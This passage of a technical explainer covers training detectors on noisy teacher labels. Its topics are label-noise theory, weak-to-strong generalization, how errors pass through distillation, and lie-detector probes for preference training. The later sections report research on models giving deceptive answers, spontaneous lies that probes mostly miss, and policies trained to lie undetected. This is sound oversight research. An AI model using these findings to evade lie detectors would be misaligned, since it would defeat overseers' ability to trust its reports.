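| 40% | 50,000 | 80 |

The rule is approximate. Random errors also make the labels more variable, which does further harm, especially when most responses are clear-cut. But Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that no learning method can avoid the dependence on 1 − 2e in the worst case.

The rule also helps a developer decide how to spend a labeling budget. Suppose the budget covers 6,000 calls to the teacher. At a random error rate of 5%, labeling 2,000 responses three times each and taking the majority gives a seed worth about 1,940 correct labels, while labeling 6,000 different responses once gives one worth 4,860. At an error rate of 20%, the figures are about 1,250 and 2,160. If responses are cheap to generate, labeling new ones is a better use of the budget for training than relabeling old ones.

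### When random errors don't average out

Label errors average out only if the detector treats similar responses alike. A detector with enough capacity can instead memorize each response's label, even when the label is wrong. Large language models can do this easily, and so can simple probes. A linear probe that takes 4,096 activations as input can usually fit any set of labels for 2,000 responses perfectly, unless the developer limits the size of its weights or stops training early.

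Rare faults are a problem even without memorization, because there are few labels to average. If the teacher randomly misses 20% of bad responses, a fault that appears once in the seed has a 20% chance of a wrong label, and one that appears three times has a 10% chance that most of its labels are wrong. For a fault that appears thirty times, that chance is negligible. Loss correction doesn't solve this. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that it improves on memorizing the noisy labels for frequent examples but fails with substantial probability on rare ones.

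The detector must also be flexible enough to represent the right answer under noise. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem about how badly linear classifiers can fail under noise. The theorem covers a family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, a common choice for probes. For any such loss, and any random error rate above zero and below one half, they constructed a dataset of three distinct points that a straight line separates perfectly. Minimizing the loss on the noisy labels, even with unlimited data, gives a linear classifier that is wrong half the time.

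*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that the failure arises because these losses keep growing as a classifier contradicts a label more confidently. A wrong label on a clear-cut example therefore produces a very large loss. A linear classifier has few ways to reduce that loss, and may do so by misclassifying borderline examples it could have gotten right.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved that a loss tolerates random label errors if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, C, and both labels are flipped at the same rate, e, below one half. The average loss on noisy labels is then (1 − e) × loss for the true label + e × (C − loss for the true label), which simplifies to (1 − 2e) × loss for the true label + eC. Because 1 − 2e is positive, whatever minimizes the loss on true labels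 also minimizes the loss on noisy ones. None of the standard convex losses has a constant sum. The sigmoid loss does, but it isn't convex, which makes it harder to minimize.

A loss that tolerates label noise can still produce an inaccurate classifier. Long and Servedio studied the "unhinged" loss, a straight line that is convex and meets the condition for noise tolerance because it can take negative values. This loss falls as much when a classifier becomes surer of an example it already gets right as when it corrects one it gets wrong. They found another set of three points on which minimizing the loss gives an error rate of one half, even when every label is correct.

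These examples are worst cases, and they concern linear classifiers. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects citations of the 2010 theorem, several of which describe it as a flaw of convex losses without mentioning the restriction to linear models. Even linear classifiers can do very well when trained on noisy labels if their input features are good. Zhu and colleagues trained one on features from a large pretrained image model, without correcting for noise, and got the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of images with labeling mistakes made by real annotators. A probe on a language model's activations has a similar design, so the three-point examples are only weak evidence that a probe will fail, though they are still a reason to test it on clean labels.

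### Errors that depend on the response

The results above assume that a and m are the same for every response, but real labels often violate this assumption. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test that rejected constant error rates in a dataset of clothing images. It also notes that most loss corrections assume constant rates. Researchers call errors whose rate varies from example to example instance-dependent noise.

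The basic formula still holds for each response, with that response's own a and m. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, used it to work out which kinds of varying error still permit recovery. In one kind, the error rate differs between responses, but each response's rate is below one half and would be the same whether the response was good or bad. The chance of a "bad" label then exceeds one half exactly when p does. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, a detector with a cutoff of one half makes the same decisions as one trained on true labels.

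If the teacher mislabels good and bad responses equally often, 50% is the only cutoff that does not shift with its error rate. A developer who wants few misses might flag every response with at least a 20% chance of being bad. A response right at that threshold has a 23% chance of being labeled "bad" on topics where the teacher errs 5% of the time and a 38% chance where it errs 30% of the time, so no single cutoff on the chance of a "bad" label is right for both.

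Label errors can also change how the detector ranks responses. Suppose one response is 90% likely to be bad on a topic where the teacher errs 40% of the time, and another is 70% likely to be bad on a topic where it errs 5% of the time. The teacher labels them "bad" 58% and 68% of the time, so the detector ranks the second as worse. Both scores are still above one half, but a developer who builds preference pairs by comparing scores would prefer the first response, which is more likely to be bad.

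Menon and colleagues proved that label errors leave the ranking unchanged if they are most common on truly ambiguous responses and become rarer as p approaches 0 or 1. The proof also requires a condition on the gap between a and m, which always holds when the two are equal. They tested this kind of error on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels mostly near the boundary between the two. With 16% of the training labels flipped, a simple regression still classified 98.7% of the test images correctly, and with 30% flipped, 94.5%.

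That pattern is plausible for people who make more mistakes on close calls, but a teacher that lacks knowledge also makes mistakes on clear cases. A wrong date is certainly bad, so p is 1, yet the teacher in the example misses it every time. For any certainly bad response, the chance of a "bad" label is 1 − m. When m is above one half, "good" is the more likely label, and more data from the same teacher only makes a detector more certain of it. In the example, the teacher labels 0% of responses with wrong dates "bad", compared with 5% of faultless responses. A detector that could recognize wrong dates and fitted the labels exactly would therefore treat them as a sign of quality, though real detectors do not always copy their teacher's mistakes this closely.

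A better algorithm can't solve this from the seed alone, because the labels would be the same whether the 40 dates are wrong and the teacher missed them all, or the dates are right and so is the teacher. Im and Grigas (2023) proved a general form of this limit in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. If error rates can depend on both the response and its true label, then in the worst case some error proportional to the noise remains, however much data there is. Removing it takes clean labels or strong assumptions about the errors.

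Zhu and colleagues put bounds on the error that remains. Let s be the share of responses for which the teacher's more likely label is wrong. With two possible labels, no method can guarantee an error rate less than s/2 above the best possible. Given enough data and a suitable model, ordinary training that ignores the noise comes within s of the best possible rate. For the wrong dates, s is 2%, but those responses contain a tenth of all the faults.

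### Reward models and preference data

Error rates are especially likely to vary in preference labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to reschedule something for 10 AM. If one response changes the time to 2 PM, nearly every labeler will prefer the other. But if one response offers practical help and another offers sympathy, reasonable labelers will disagree, so the label depends on who gives it. An AI teacher adds errors where its knowledge is weak or where a feature such as length biases its judgment.

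*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five preference datasets. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 48% for a large set of human preferences. The estimate for UltraFeedback is 6.1%, and for another large set of human preferences it is 39%. The estimates were made with Cleanlab, which flags labels that disagree with a model's predictions. This method is likely to count some correct labels on hard examples as errors, and to miss errors so consistent that the model learns to predict them. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how inconsistent the labels are than of how many are wrong.

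The same paper introduces SelectiveRM, a training method that drops a set share of the labels, those that disagree most with the reward model's scores for similar responses. The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the trained reward models predicted the original labels, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, R² rose from 0.087 with ordinary training to 0.308 with SelectiveRM. On UltraFeedback, it rose from 0.395 to 0.461.

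SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and the researchers acknowledge that it may struggle when errors follow a regular pattern. For example, forty wrong dates all labeled "good" are perfectly consistent. If the teacher had labeled one of them correctly by luck, the method might well drop that label.

*CleanRM* addresses varying error rates more directly, using a small set of clean labels. A small network estimates a and m for each response. Rearranging the basic formula turns each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, (label − a)/(1 − a − m), where the noisy label is 1 or 0. Training adjusts the network so that these estimates, together with the content of the responses, match the clean set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues, using each response's estimated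 error rates.

The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others at rates that varied by response. R² for the resulting reward models was:

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all | Separate rates for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

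Correcting with one overall rate gave 54% of the full improvement on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of separate rates, because the single-rate version also treated false alarms and misses as equally common. The experiment used simulated noise, so it doesn't show how well the method would estimate a real teacher's errors.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training reward models on HelpSteer2, a later set of ratings, after adding either random errors or systematic shifts to the ratings. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without added noise and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% with the shifts, while random errors lowered it gradually. The shifts probably did little harm because moving the whole scale leaves most of the ordering intact. A teacher that is equally harsh on everything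 can still rank responses correctly, but being too lenient only about dates would put some responses in the wrong order.

For errors of that kind, the responses with clean labels have to include some with the fault. If experts checked a random 5% of the example's seed, or 100 responses, they could expect to find two wrong dates, which is too few to estimate how often the teacher misses them.

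## Blind spots: when the detector copies the teacher and when it corrects it

The ideal detector in the example is more accurate than its teacher (98% against 93.1%), but it inherits the teacher's entire blind spot for wrong dates.

A developer without true labels can't see any of this. The usual substitute is to score the detector against the teacher's labels:

| True content | Responses | Detector flags | Teacher labels bad | Detector and teacher agree |
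|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Other fault | 360 | 360 | 342 | 342 |
| No fault | 1,600 | 0 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Total | 2,000 | 360 | 422 | 1,902 |

The detector and the teacher agree on 95.1% of responses. The detector is right on all 98 where they differ. Its 40 real mistakes are all among the agreements, where they count as correct. A developer who reviewed only the disagreements would find the teacher's random errors but none of the wrong dates.

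A perfect detector would also catch the dates, so it would agree with the teacher on only 1,862 responses, or 93.1%. A developer choosing between the two detectors by agreement would therefore pick the one with the blind spot.

*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) reports results for small models that predict where a person in a picture is looking. One student model learned from a vision-language model's labels and another from the dataset's own annotations. When each was scored on the kind of labels it had learned from, the first looked better, with an error of 0.172 compared with 0.210. When the first student was scored on the annotations instead, its error was 0.325.

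### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can learn from a weaker teacher's imperfect labels and end up more accurate than the teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Plain fine-tuning left the student far short of GPT-4's full ability, but adding a loss term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

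In these pipelines, the teacher is usually the more capable model, but the detector can still correct the teacher's errors if it has information that the labels lack. For instance, the activations that a probe uses may encode a fact that the teacher got wrong. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that such correction is possible in a simplified setting, where the student learns easy features from the teacher and uses its own broader pre-training for features the teacher can't capture.

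*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) works out when a student will correct its teacher. In its setting, a teacher that mislabels an example gives it the same wrong label every time, so the teacher's errors are not random noise.

Their argument starts from each response's neighbors, which are similar responses such as paraphrases. A student is robust if it gives a response and its neighbors the same label.

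Among responses with the same true label, such as the truly bad ones, the teacher labels some correctly and mislabels others. The data have expansion if the correctly labeled responses have enough neighbors among the mislabeled ones. Specifically, if a large enough set makes up a share p of the correctly labeled responses, its neighbors must make up more than c × p of the mislabeled ones, where the constant c measures the expansion. This condition only has to hold for sets that some student of the chosen type could get right.

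Now suppose the student is right on a share p of the correctly labeled responses. If it is robust, it gives their neighbors the same label, which is also right, so it corrects more than c × p of the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. With two possible labels, its effect on the student's error is simple to calculate:

true error = disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 2r)

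Here α is the teacher's error rate in the group, and r is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. A mistake that the student copies adds to its true error but not to its disagreement with the teacher. A mistake that it corrects does the opposite. The theorem requires the student to fit the teacher's labels well enough that p is at least three-quarters, which makes r at least 0.75c. For a fully robust student, this gives:

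true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

As an example of expansion, if ten responses make the same false claim in different words, the teacher might label nine of them bad and one good. A detector that treats paraphrases alike must flag all ten or pass all ten. Flagging them contradicts one label, while passing them contradicts nine, so training favors flagging and the detector corrects the teacher's mistake. If the ten responses instead give the same wrong date and the teacher labels all of them good, passing them contradicts no label. These mistakes fill their whole region, so they have no correctly labeled neighbors to correct them.

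The running example contains both kinds. Of its 400 bad responses, the teacher mislabels 58, so α is 14.5%. The ideal detector disagrees with the teacher on 18 of the 400 (4.5%), each time correcting one of the 58 mistakes. The formula gives 4.5% + 14.5% × (1 − 36/58) = 10%, which matches the 40 wrong dates out of 400. The theorem also assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of each group. If the developer treated wrong dates as a separate group, the teacher would be right on none of them, and the assumption would fail.

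Robustness may even make wrong dates harder to catch. A response that dates a battle to 1643 instead of 1642 is nearly identical to the correct one, which the teacher rightly labels good. A detector that gives similar texts the same label will label both good.

Lang and colleagues also proved a result about coverage expansion, their term for a student generalizing to examples that the teacher leaves unlabeled, for instance because it is unsure. The result requires the unlabeled examples to have enough neighbors among both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled ones. In the ideal case, with c equal to one and a fully robust student, the student's error on the unlabeled examples is at most (d − α)/(1 − 2α), where d is its rate of disagreement with the teacher on the labeled ones. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time (α = 0.10) and the student disagrees with it 12% of the time (d = 0.12),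 the bound is 2.5%.

To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used a crude teacher for movie reviews. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), so it was similar in design to a probe. They used AI-written paraphrases as neighbors to estimate the expansion. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

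| Reviews that the teacher labeled | Teacher's error | Estimated expansion (c) | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. A tighter version of the theorem predicted this difference, with bounds of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. On reviews the teacher hadn't labeled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These results come from one dataset, and the researchers could only approximate the expansion.

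### Which data make correction possible

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on this theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization through the Data-Centric Lens* to ask what kind of examples a student needs. They distinguish easy patterns, which the teacher can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. When examples contain both, the teacher labels them correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can use those labels to learn the hard one. The student can then recognize the hard pattern in examples that contain only that pattern.

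For instance, some responses with a wrong date might also contradict themselves by saying that a person died before being born. A teacher without the right date would still label these responses bad. A detector with access to the right date could learn from these labels that wrong dates are a fault, then flag them in responses with no contradiction. The detector can't learn this from the seed in the example, because the teacher labels every response with a wrong date as good.

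The number of overlapping examples limits how well the student learns the hard pattern, however large the dataset is. In a synthetic test by Shin and colleagues, a student with very few overlapping examples performed poorly and could even get worse at the easy patterns. As the share of overlapping examples grew, the student's accuracy rose sharply and eventually approached that of a model trained on true labels.

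Shin and colleagues also propose a way to find overlapping examples. They first select examples on which the teacher has low confidence, assuming these contain only the hard pattern, then look for confidently labeled examples that resemble them. A teacher that is confidently wrong about dates would break this assumption. In the gaze study, confidence was a poor guide to errors in object labels. The researchers replaced 52% of an object detector's labels with correct annotations, and the remaining error was higher when they chose the labels by low confidence (0.134) than at random (0.118).

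The mix of examples also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied teachers that rely on misleading cues, such as treating a pasture in the background as a sign that the animal is a cow. Cows in deserts are a minority group in this example. In the paper's simplified model, if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the student's, the student always surpasses the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped consistently on several image benchmarks. A developer who uses a commercial model as the teacher doesn't know what it was trained on, so it is hard to check whether the shares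 match.

Correction can also be temporary. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed small image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training, but training too long can undo some of the benefit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models as the amount of data grows. Students larger than their teachers surpassed them only when teacher output was limited. With enough of it, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, since a larger student can reproduce everything the teacher does. A small seed and early stopping may therefore help a capable detector keep more of its own knowledge.

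### How an error passes to a student

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teacher models and measured how much of it their students picked up. In the main task, the model scored eight items and returned the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on a set of lists, about one in five of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19% to 22% of their outputs. Before distillation, the students did so in at most one output in 808.

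The simplest way to train the student was to fine-tune it on outputs written by the teacher. The alternative was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own outputs and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. The difference between the two sets of probabilities can be measured in either direction with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's, then:

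forward KL = sum of q × log(q/p) over all tokens

reverse KL = sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens

Forward KL gives most weight to the tokens the teacher would choose, and reverse KL to those the student would choose. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of outputs that stopped early, for one student from each model family.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Fine-tuning on teacher outputs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
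|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Models fine-tuned on the teacher's outputs made the error about as often as the teacher did. Forward KL added 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps, and reverse KL added almost nothing.

The difference comes largely from how hard each method pushes on a choice that the student rarely makes. In a simplified model with two options, let q and p be the teacher's and the student's probabilities of stopping early. A training step then changes the student's log-odds of stopping early in proportion to:

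forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

If the teacher stops early 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the forward KL update is about 0.2 and the reverse KL update about 0.004, so the forward update is nearly fifty times larger. To test this explanation, Li, Jiang and colleagues scaled the reverse KL updates up to the size of the forward ones, but only at the point where the list could end early. The student then learned the error in every run on both pairs of models they tested. They note that the formula predicts the direction of the effect but not its speed.

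Reverse KL mostly delayed the error rather than blocking it. When training ran for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached the teacher's error rate. A student that made the error at the start, even in 0.11% of its outputs, reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps.

Training a detector on labels resembles the two methods that passed the error on quickly. Detectors usually minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the teacher's label. With hard labels, this is the same as fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, except that each output is a single word. With probabilities as labels, cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a term the detector can't affect, so training has the same result. In both cases the push on the detector's log-odds is q − p, which doesn't shrink when the detector rarely makes the mistake.

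Suppose a detector can recognize wrong dates from the start and gives responses containing them a 1% chance of being good. If the teacher always labels these responses good, the initial push toward "good" is 0.99, close to the largest possible, and training works directly against what the detector learned in pre-training. But if the detector treats wrong dates like other factual errors, the teacher's correct labels on those errors also pull it toward flagging wrong dates. This is the effect of correctly labeled neighbors in the theory of Lang and colleagues.

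A cutoff can hide an error that a student has copied. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that their Qwen3 students made the planted error at the teacher's rate when their outputs were sampled, but looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so almost never picks an option with a 20% probability. Likewise, a detector with a cutoff of one half can copy a 20% miss rate into its scores and still flag every response with the fault.

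### When a checker shares the teacher's blind spot

The error in *ErrOPD* was artificial. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced one that arose naturally in image generation. Their main student was the original image generator SD3.5-Medium, and their teacher was a version of it that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. An automatic checker decided which of the teacher's images were good enough for the student to learn from.

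The checker finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and compares the centers of the boxes. It generally worked well. On a test of counting and positions, a student trained on the teacher's first image for each of 1,000 prompts scored 84.8. A student trained on the first image the checker accepted for each prompt scored 90.5, higher than the teacher's 85.4.

But the checker can't distinguish an object resting on another from one floating above it. The teacher's reinforcement learning had used the same kind of rule as its reward, and the teacher often drew floating objects when the prompt said "on top of". On a test of 200 prompts about objects in contact, the original model scored 94.0 and the teacher 77.3. Filtering the training images with the checker had added 5.7 points on counting and positions, but on this test the student trained on checked images scored 86.0, slightly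 below the 87.2 of the student trained on unchecked ones.

To find out whether the checker or the teacher was responsible, Wang and colleagues varied both. They put 119 "on top of" prompts into a training set of 1,000 and took the images for them either from the teacher or from the original model. They selected the images with either the box checker or a stricter one, which required that both objects be present and that Gemini, a vision-language model, confirm that they touched. Gemini judged that 40 of the 119 teacher images accepted by the box checker showed floating objects. The students' scores on the contact test were:

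| Source of the "on top of" images | Box checker | Stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Original model | 95.3 | 95.1 |

The choice of checker made a 5.7-point difference with the teacher's images and almost none with the original model's. The box checker's blind spot did harm only when the images contained the error it couldn't detect. Results with a different teacher, Qwen-Image, support this. Qwen-Image scored 99.0 on the contact test, and its students did slightly better with box-checked images (96.7) than with unchecked ones (95.3).

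Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the images that had passed the stricter checker with floating ones that the box checker had accepted:

| Floating images added | Share of all training images | Score on the contact test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89.9 |
| 33 | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 65 | 6.5% | 81.8 |
| 98 | 9.8% | 76.1 |

The score fell with every increase in all three training runs, but the score for counting and positions never moved by more than a point. A developer watching only the second score would have missed the damage.

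AI models judged all the images, and no person checked them. The stricter checker also changed two things at once, adding the contact check and dropping the box rule. But a second AI judge measured nearly the same benefit from it, 5.2 points, and a student with a different architecture gained 7.3 points. There is good evidence that the student learned the error from images that the checker had wrongly accepted.

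In this case, the checker's blind spot came from a human-written rule, and the teacher probably learned to draw floating objects because that rule rewarded them. A detector trained on a teacher's labels can acquire the teacher's blind spot directly. If a developer uses that detector to filter the same teacher's responses, the blind spots of the detector and the teacher are likely to overlap from the start.

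### What decides between copying and correcting

A student can copy only the mistakes it can represent. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with their movie reviews. A classifier that counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match all the teacher's labels and correct none of its mistakes. A classifier on sentence embeddings can't easily separate reviews by those two words, so it learns something closer to the sentiment. Burns and colleagues concluded from tests with artificial errors that the structure of a teacher's mistakes matters greatly, along with its accuracy.

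Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for students that fit a linear model by minimizing squared error:

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

The student inherits that part in full and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest component of the teachers' mistakes, and 6 when it can. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression, where the student inherits the teacher's errors one-to-one on whatever it has learned and filters some of the noise elsewhere. These results don't carry over exactly to detectors that output "good" or "bad", or to models that retrain all their layers.

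Filtering out a mistake doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. When a detector can't represent the teacher's mistake, its output depends on how the teacher labeled all the responses it can't tell apart. Suppose the teacher catches 30 of the 40 wrong dates and misses only the ten that concern one small country. A detector that recognizes wrong dates but can't distinguish between countries would flag all 40, because the teacher labeled three-quarters of them bad, and so would correct the teacher's ten misses.

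If the teacher misses all 40, as in the running example, a detector that can recognize wrong dates learns to pass them. So does one that can't tell wrong dates from right ones, because most responses with dates are good. Better labels would fix the first detector, but the second would also need better input features or a way to look dates up. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes a related case in which the teacher can't observe something that matters. The student can keep getting closer to the teacher after its true error stops falling, so a developer has to measure both its distance from the teacher and its true error to know which model to improve.

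More unlabeled responses can't show whether the detector is copying its teacher or correcting it. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, yet a student is more accurate than its teacher in one and less accurate in the other. You need correct labels to tell the situations apart, but a small number is enough.

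## Applying the detector to new data and turning its flags into preferences

The trained detector scores a pool of responses that may be many times larger than the seed. The developer then decides which scores count as flags and how to turn flags into preferences. Both decisions affect how many of the detector's errors reach the policy, as does any difference between the pool and the seed.

### Setting the threshold

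A lower threshold catches more bad responses but also flags more good ones. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe to recognize lies. With a target of 1% false alarms, it caught about 91% of lies. Catching more than 99% required a false-alarm rate above 10%.

Developers usually set the threshold on examples held back from the detector's training. If the seed is small, there are too few of these to set a strict threshold well. Suppose the detector flags none of 300 held-back good responses. If its true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^300, which is 5% when r is 1% and 74% when r is 0.1%. The developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't tell whether it is 0.5% or 0.01%. In a pool with 100,000 good responses, those rates would produce about 500 and 10 false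 alarms, respectively. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 good responses with no false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave ran into this limit with about 300 held-back examples. The strictest threshold they could set produced no false alarms on those examples and caught 50% to 60% of lies. They estimated that choosing between stricter thresholds would take thousands of examples.

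Wrong labels can distort the threshold even more. The ideal detector in the running example flags 342 of the 422 responses that the teacher labeled bad, so its catch rate appears to be 81%. The other 80 are good responses that the teacher mislabeled at random. If the developer wants an apparent catch rate of 90%, the detector must also flag 38 of those 80. It can't distinguish them from other good responses, so the developer must lower the threshold until the detector flags about 47% of all good responses. Before lowering a threshold to meet such a target, the developer should have an expert check some of the examples that the teacher labeled bad but the detector doesn't flag.

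### When the pool differs from the seed

A threshold that works on the seed may not work on the pool. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with lie detectors, using a dataset called DolusChat. In each example, an AI assistant has been told an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and a user asks a question that touches on it. Each example includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The labels come from how the answers were written, so researchers can study mismatches between datasets without a teacher's mistakes affecting the results.

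The researchers trained the matched detector, a probe, on about 3,200 DolusChat answers and applied it to about 55,000 other DolusChat pairs. They also trained probes on two other datasets and applied those probes to the same pairs. One dataset was MASK, with 990 examples in which the prompt pressures a model to lie. The other was TrueFalseFacts, with 612 simple statements, half of them false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a catch rate of 90%, the matched detector flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama models and 1.9% for Qwen models. For Llama, the rate rose to 3.7% with the MASK detector and 14% with the TrueFalseFacts detector. For Qwen, detectors trained on MASK flagged 43% to 67% of honest responses. The researchers could compare detectors at the same catch rate because they had labels for the new data. A developer without labels wouldn't know the catch rate or the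 share of honest responses flagged.

The kind of lie in the training data seems to affect how often a detector raises false alarms. One part of MASK has models deny facts given in the prompt, much as they do in DolusChat. Another has them repeat a falsehood after a user challenges it. A detector whose training data included the second part but not the first raised many more false alarms than one whose data included the first but not the second. It was also trained on fewer examples, 628 versus 784, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

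More examples of the same kind may not help a detector on new kinds of data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on lies that models told under instruction and tested them on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. They measured AUC, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest response, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the most data and access to the models' internals, the average AUC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the others. Beyond about 560 examples, more data kept improving results on familiar lies but slightly worsened them on new ones. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that even a probe that is nearly perfect on its own kind of data can fall below 0.5 on another, which means it tends to score lies lower than honest responses.

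### Other models' text and the policy's own

The pool can also differ from the seed in who wrote it. Developers often have a seed of responses from other models but want to flag the policy's own responses. In DolusChat, stronger models wrote the original answers, which are short and polished. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write new truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts, then applied a detector trained on the original answers. When set to catch a high share of the deceptive answers, the detector flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

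Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the original answers give a probe a cleaner signal because they are shorter and follow instructions better. A probe trained on them may then treat ordinary clumsiness or length in the policy's answers as a sign of lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding that a change in style alone can reduce a probe's performance to chance. Training the detector on the policy's own answers fixed much of the problem. For the 70-billion-parameter model, false alarms stayed about as low as in the original matched case, up to a catch rate of 90%.

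Even matching the author doesn't guarantee that the seed contains the right faults. Language models seldom lie without a reason, so Hollinsworth and colleagues got most of their deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive. In a test set, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive answers without such an instruction, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave 122 of its 2,928. The detectors had overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98, respectively, but flagged only 9% and 2% of these spontaneous lies. Such lies were so rare that missing them hardly affected the AUC, just as the wrong dates hardly affect the teacher's accuracy in the running example.

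This doesn't prove that the detector has a blind spot. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and some revealed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. GPT-4o-mini labeled which answers were deceptive, so some of the apparent misses may be labeling errors. Still, if the policy lies mostly without instructions, the overall AUC is a poor guide to how many of its lies the detector will catch.

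### Reviewing flagged responses or rejecting them

The damage done by a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged responses. In SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), the method Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, an expensive labeler reviews every flagged response and a cheap one judges the rest. The researchers simulated both labelers with fixed scores. A truthful response gets 1, a flagged lie gets −1, and an unflagged lie gets 2, because they assumed the cheap labeler prefers lies it doesn't recognize. The chance that a response is chosen over the other in its pair depends on the difference between their scores, so an unflagged lie beats a truthful response 73% of the time and a flagged lie does so 12% of the time.

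When an expensive labeler reviews the detector's flags, false alarms mainly cost money. In about 55,000 pairs, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% sends about 165 truthful responses to the labeler, and a rate of 67% sends nearly 37,000. Because the labeler corrected the false alarms, the trained policies lied undetected at similar rates whether the detector was matched or transferred.

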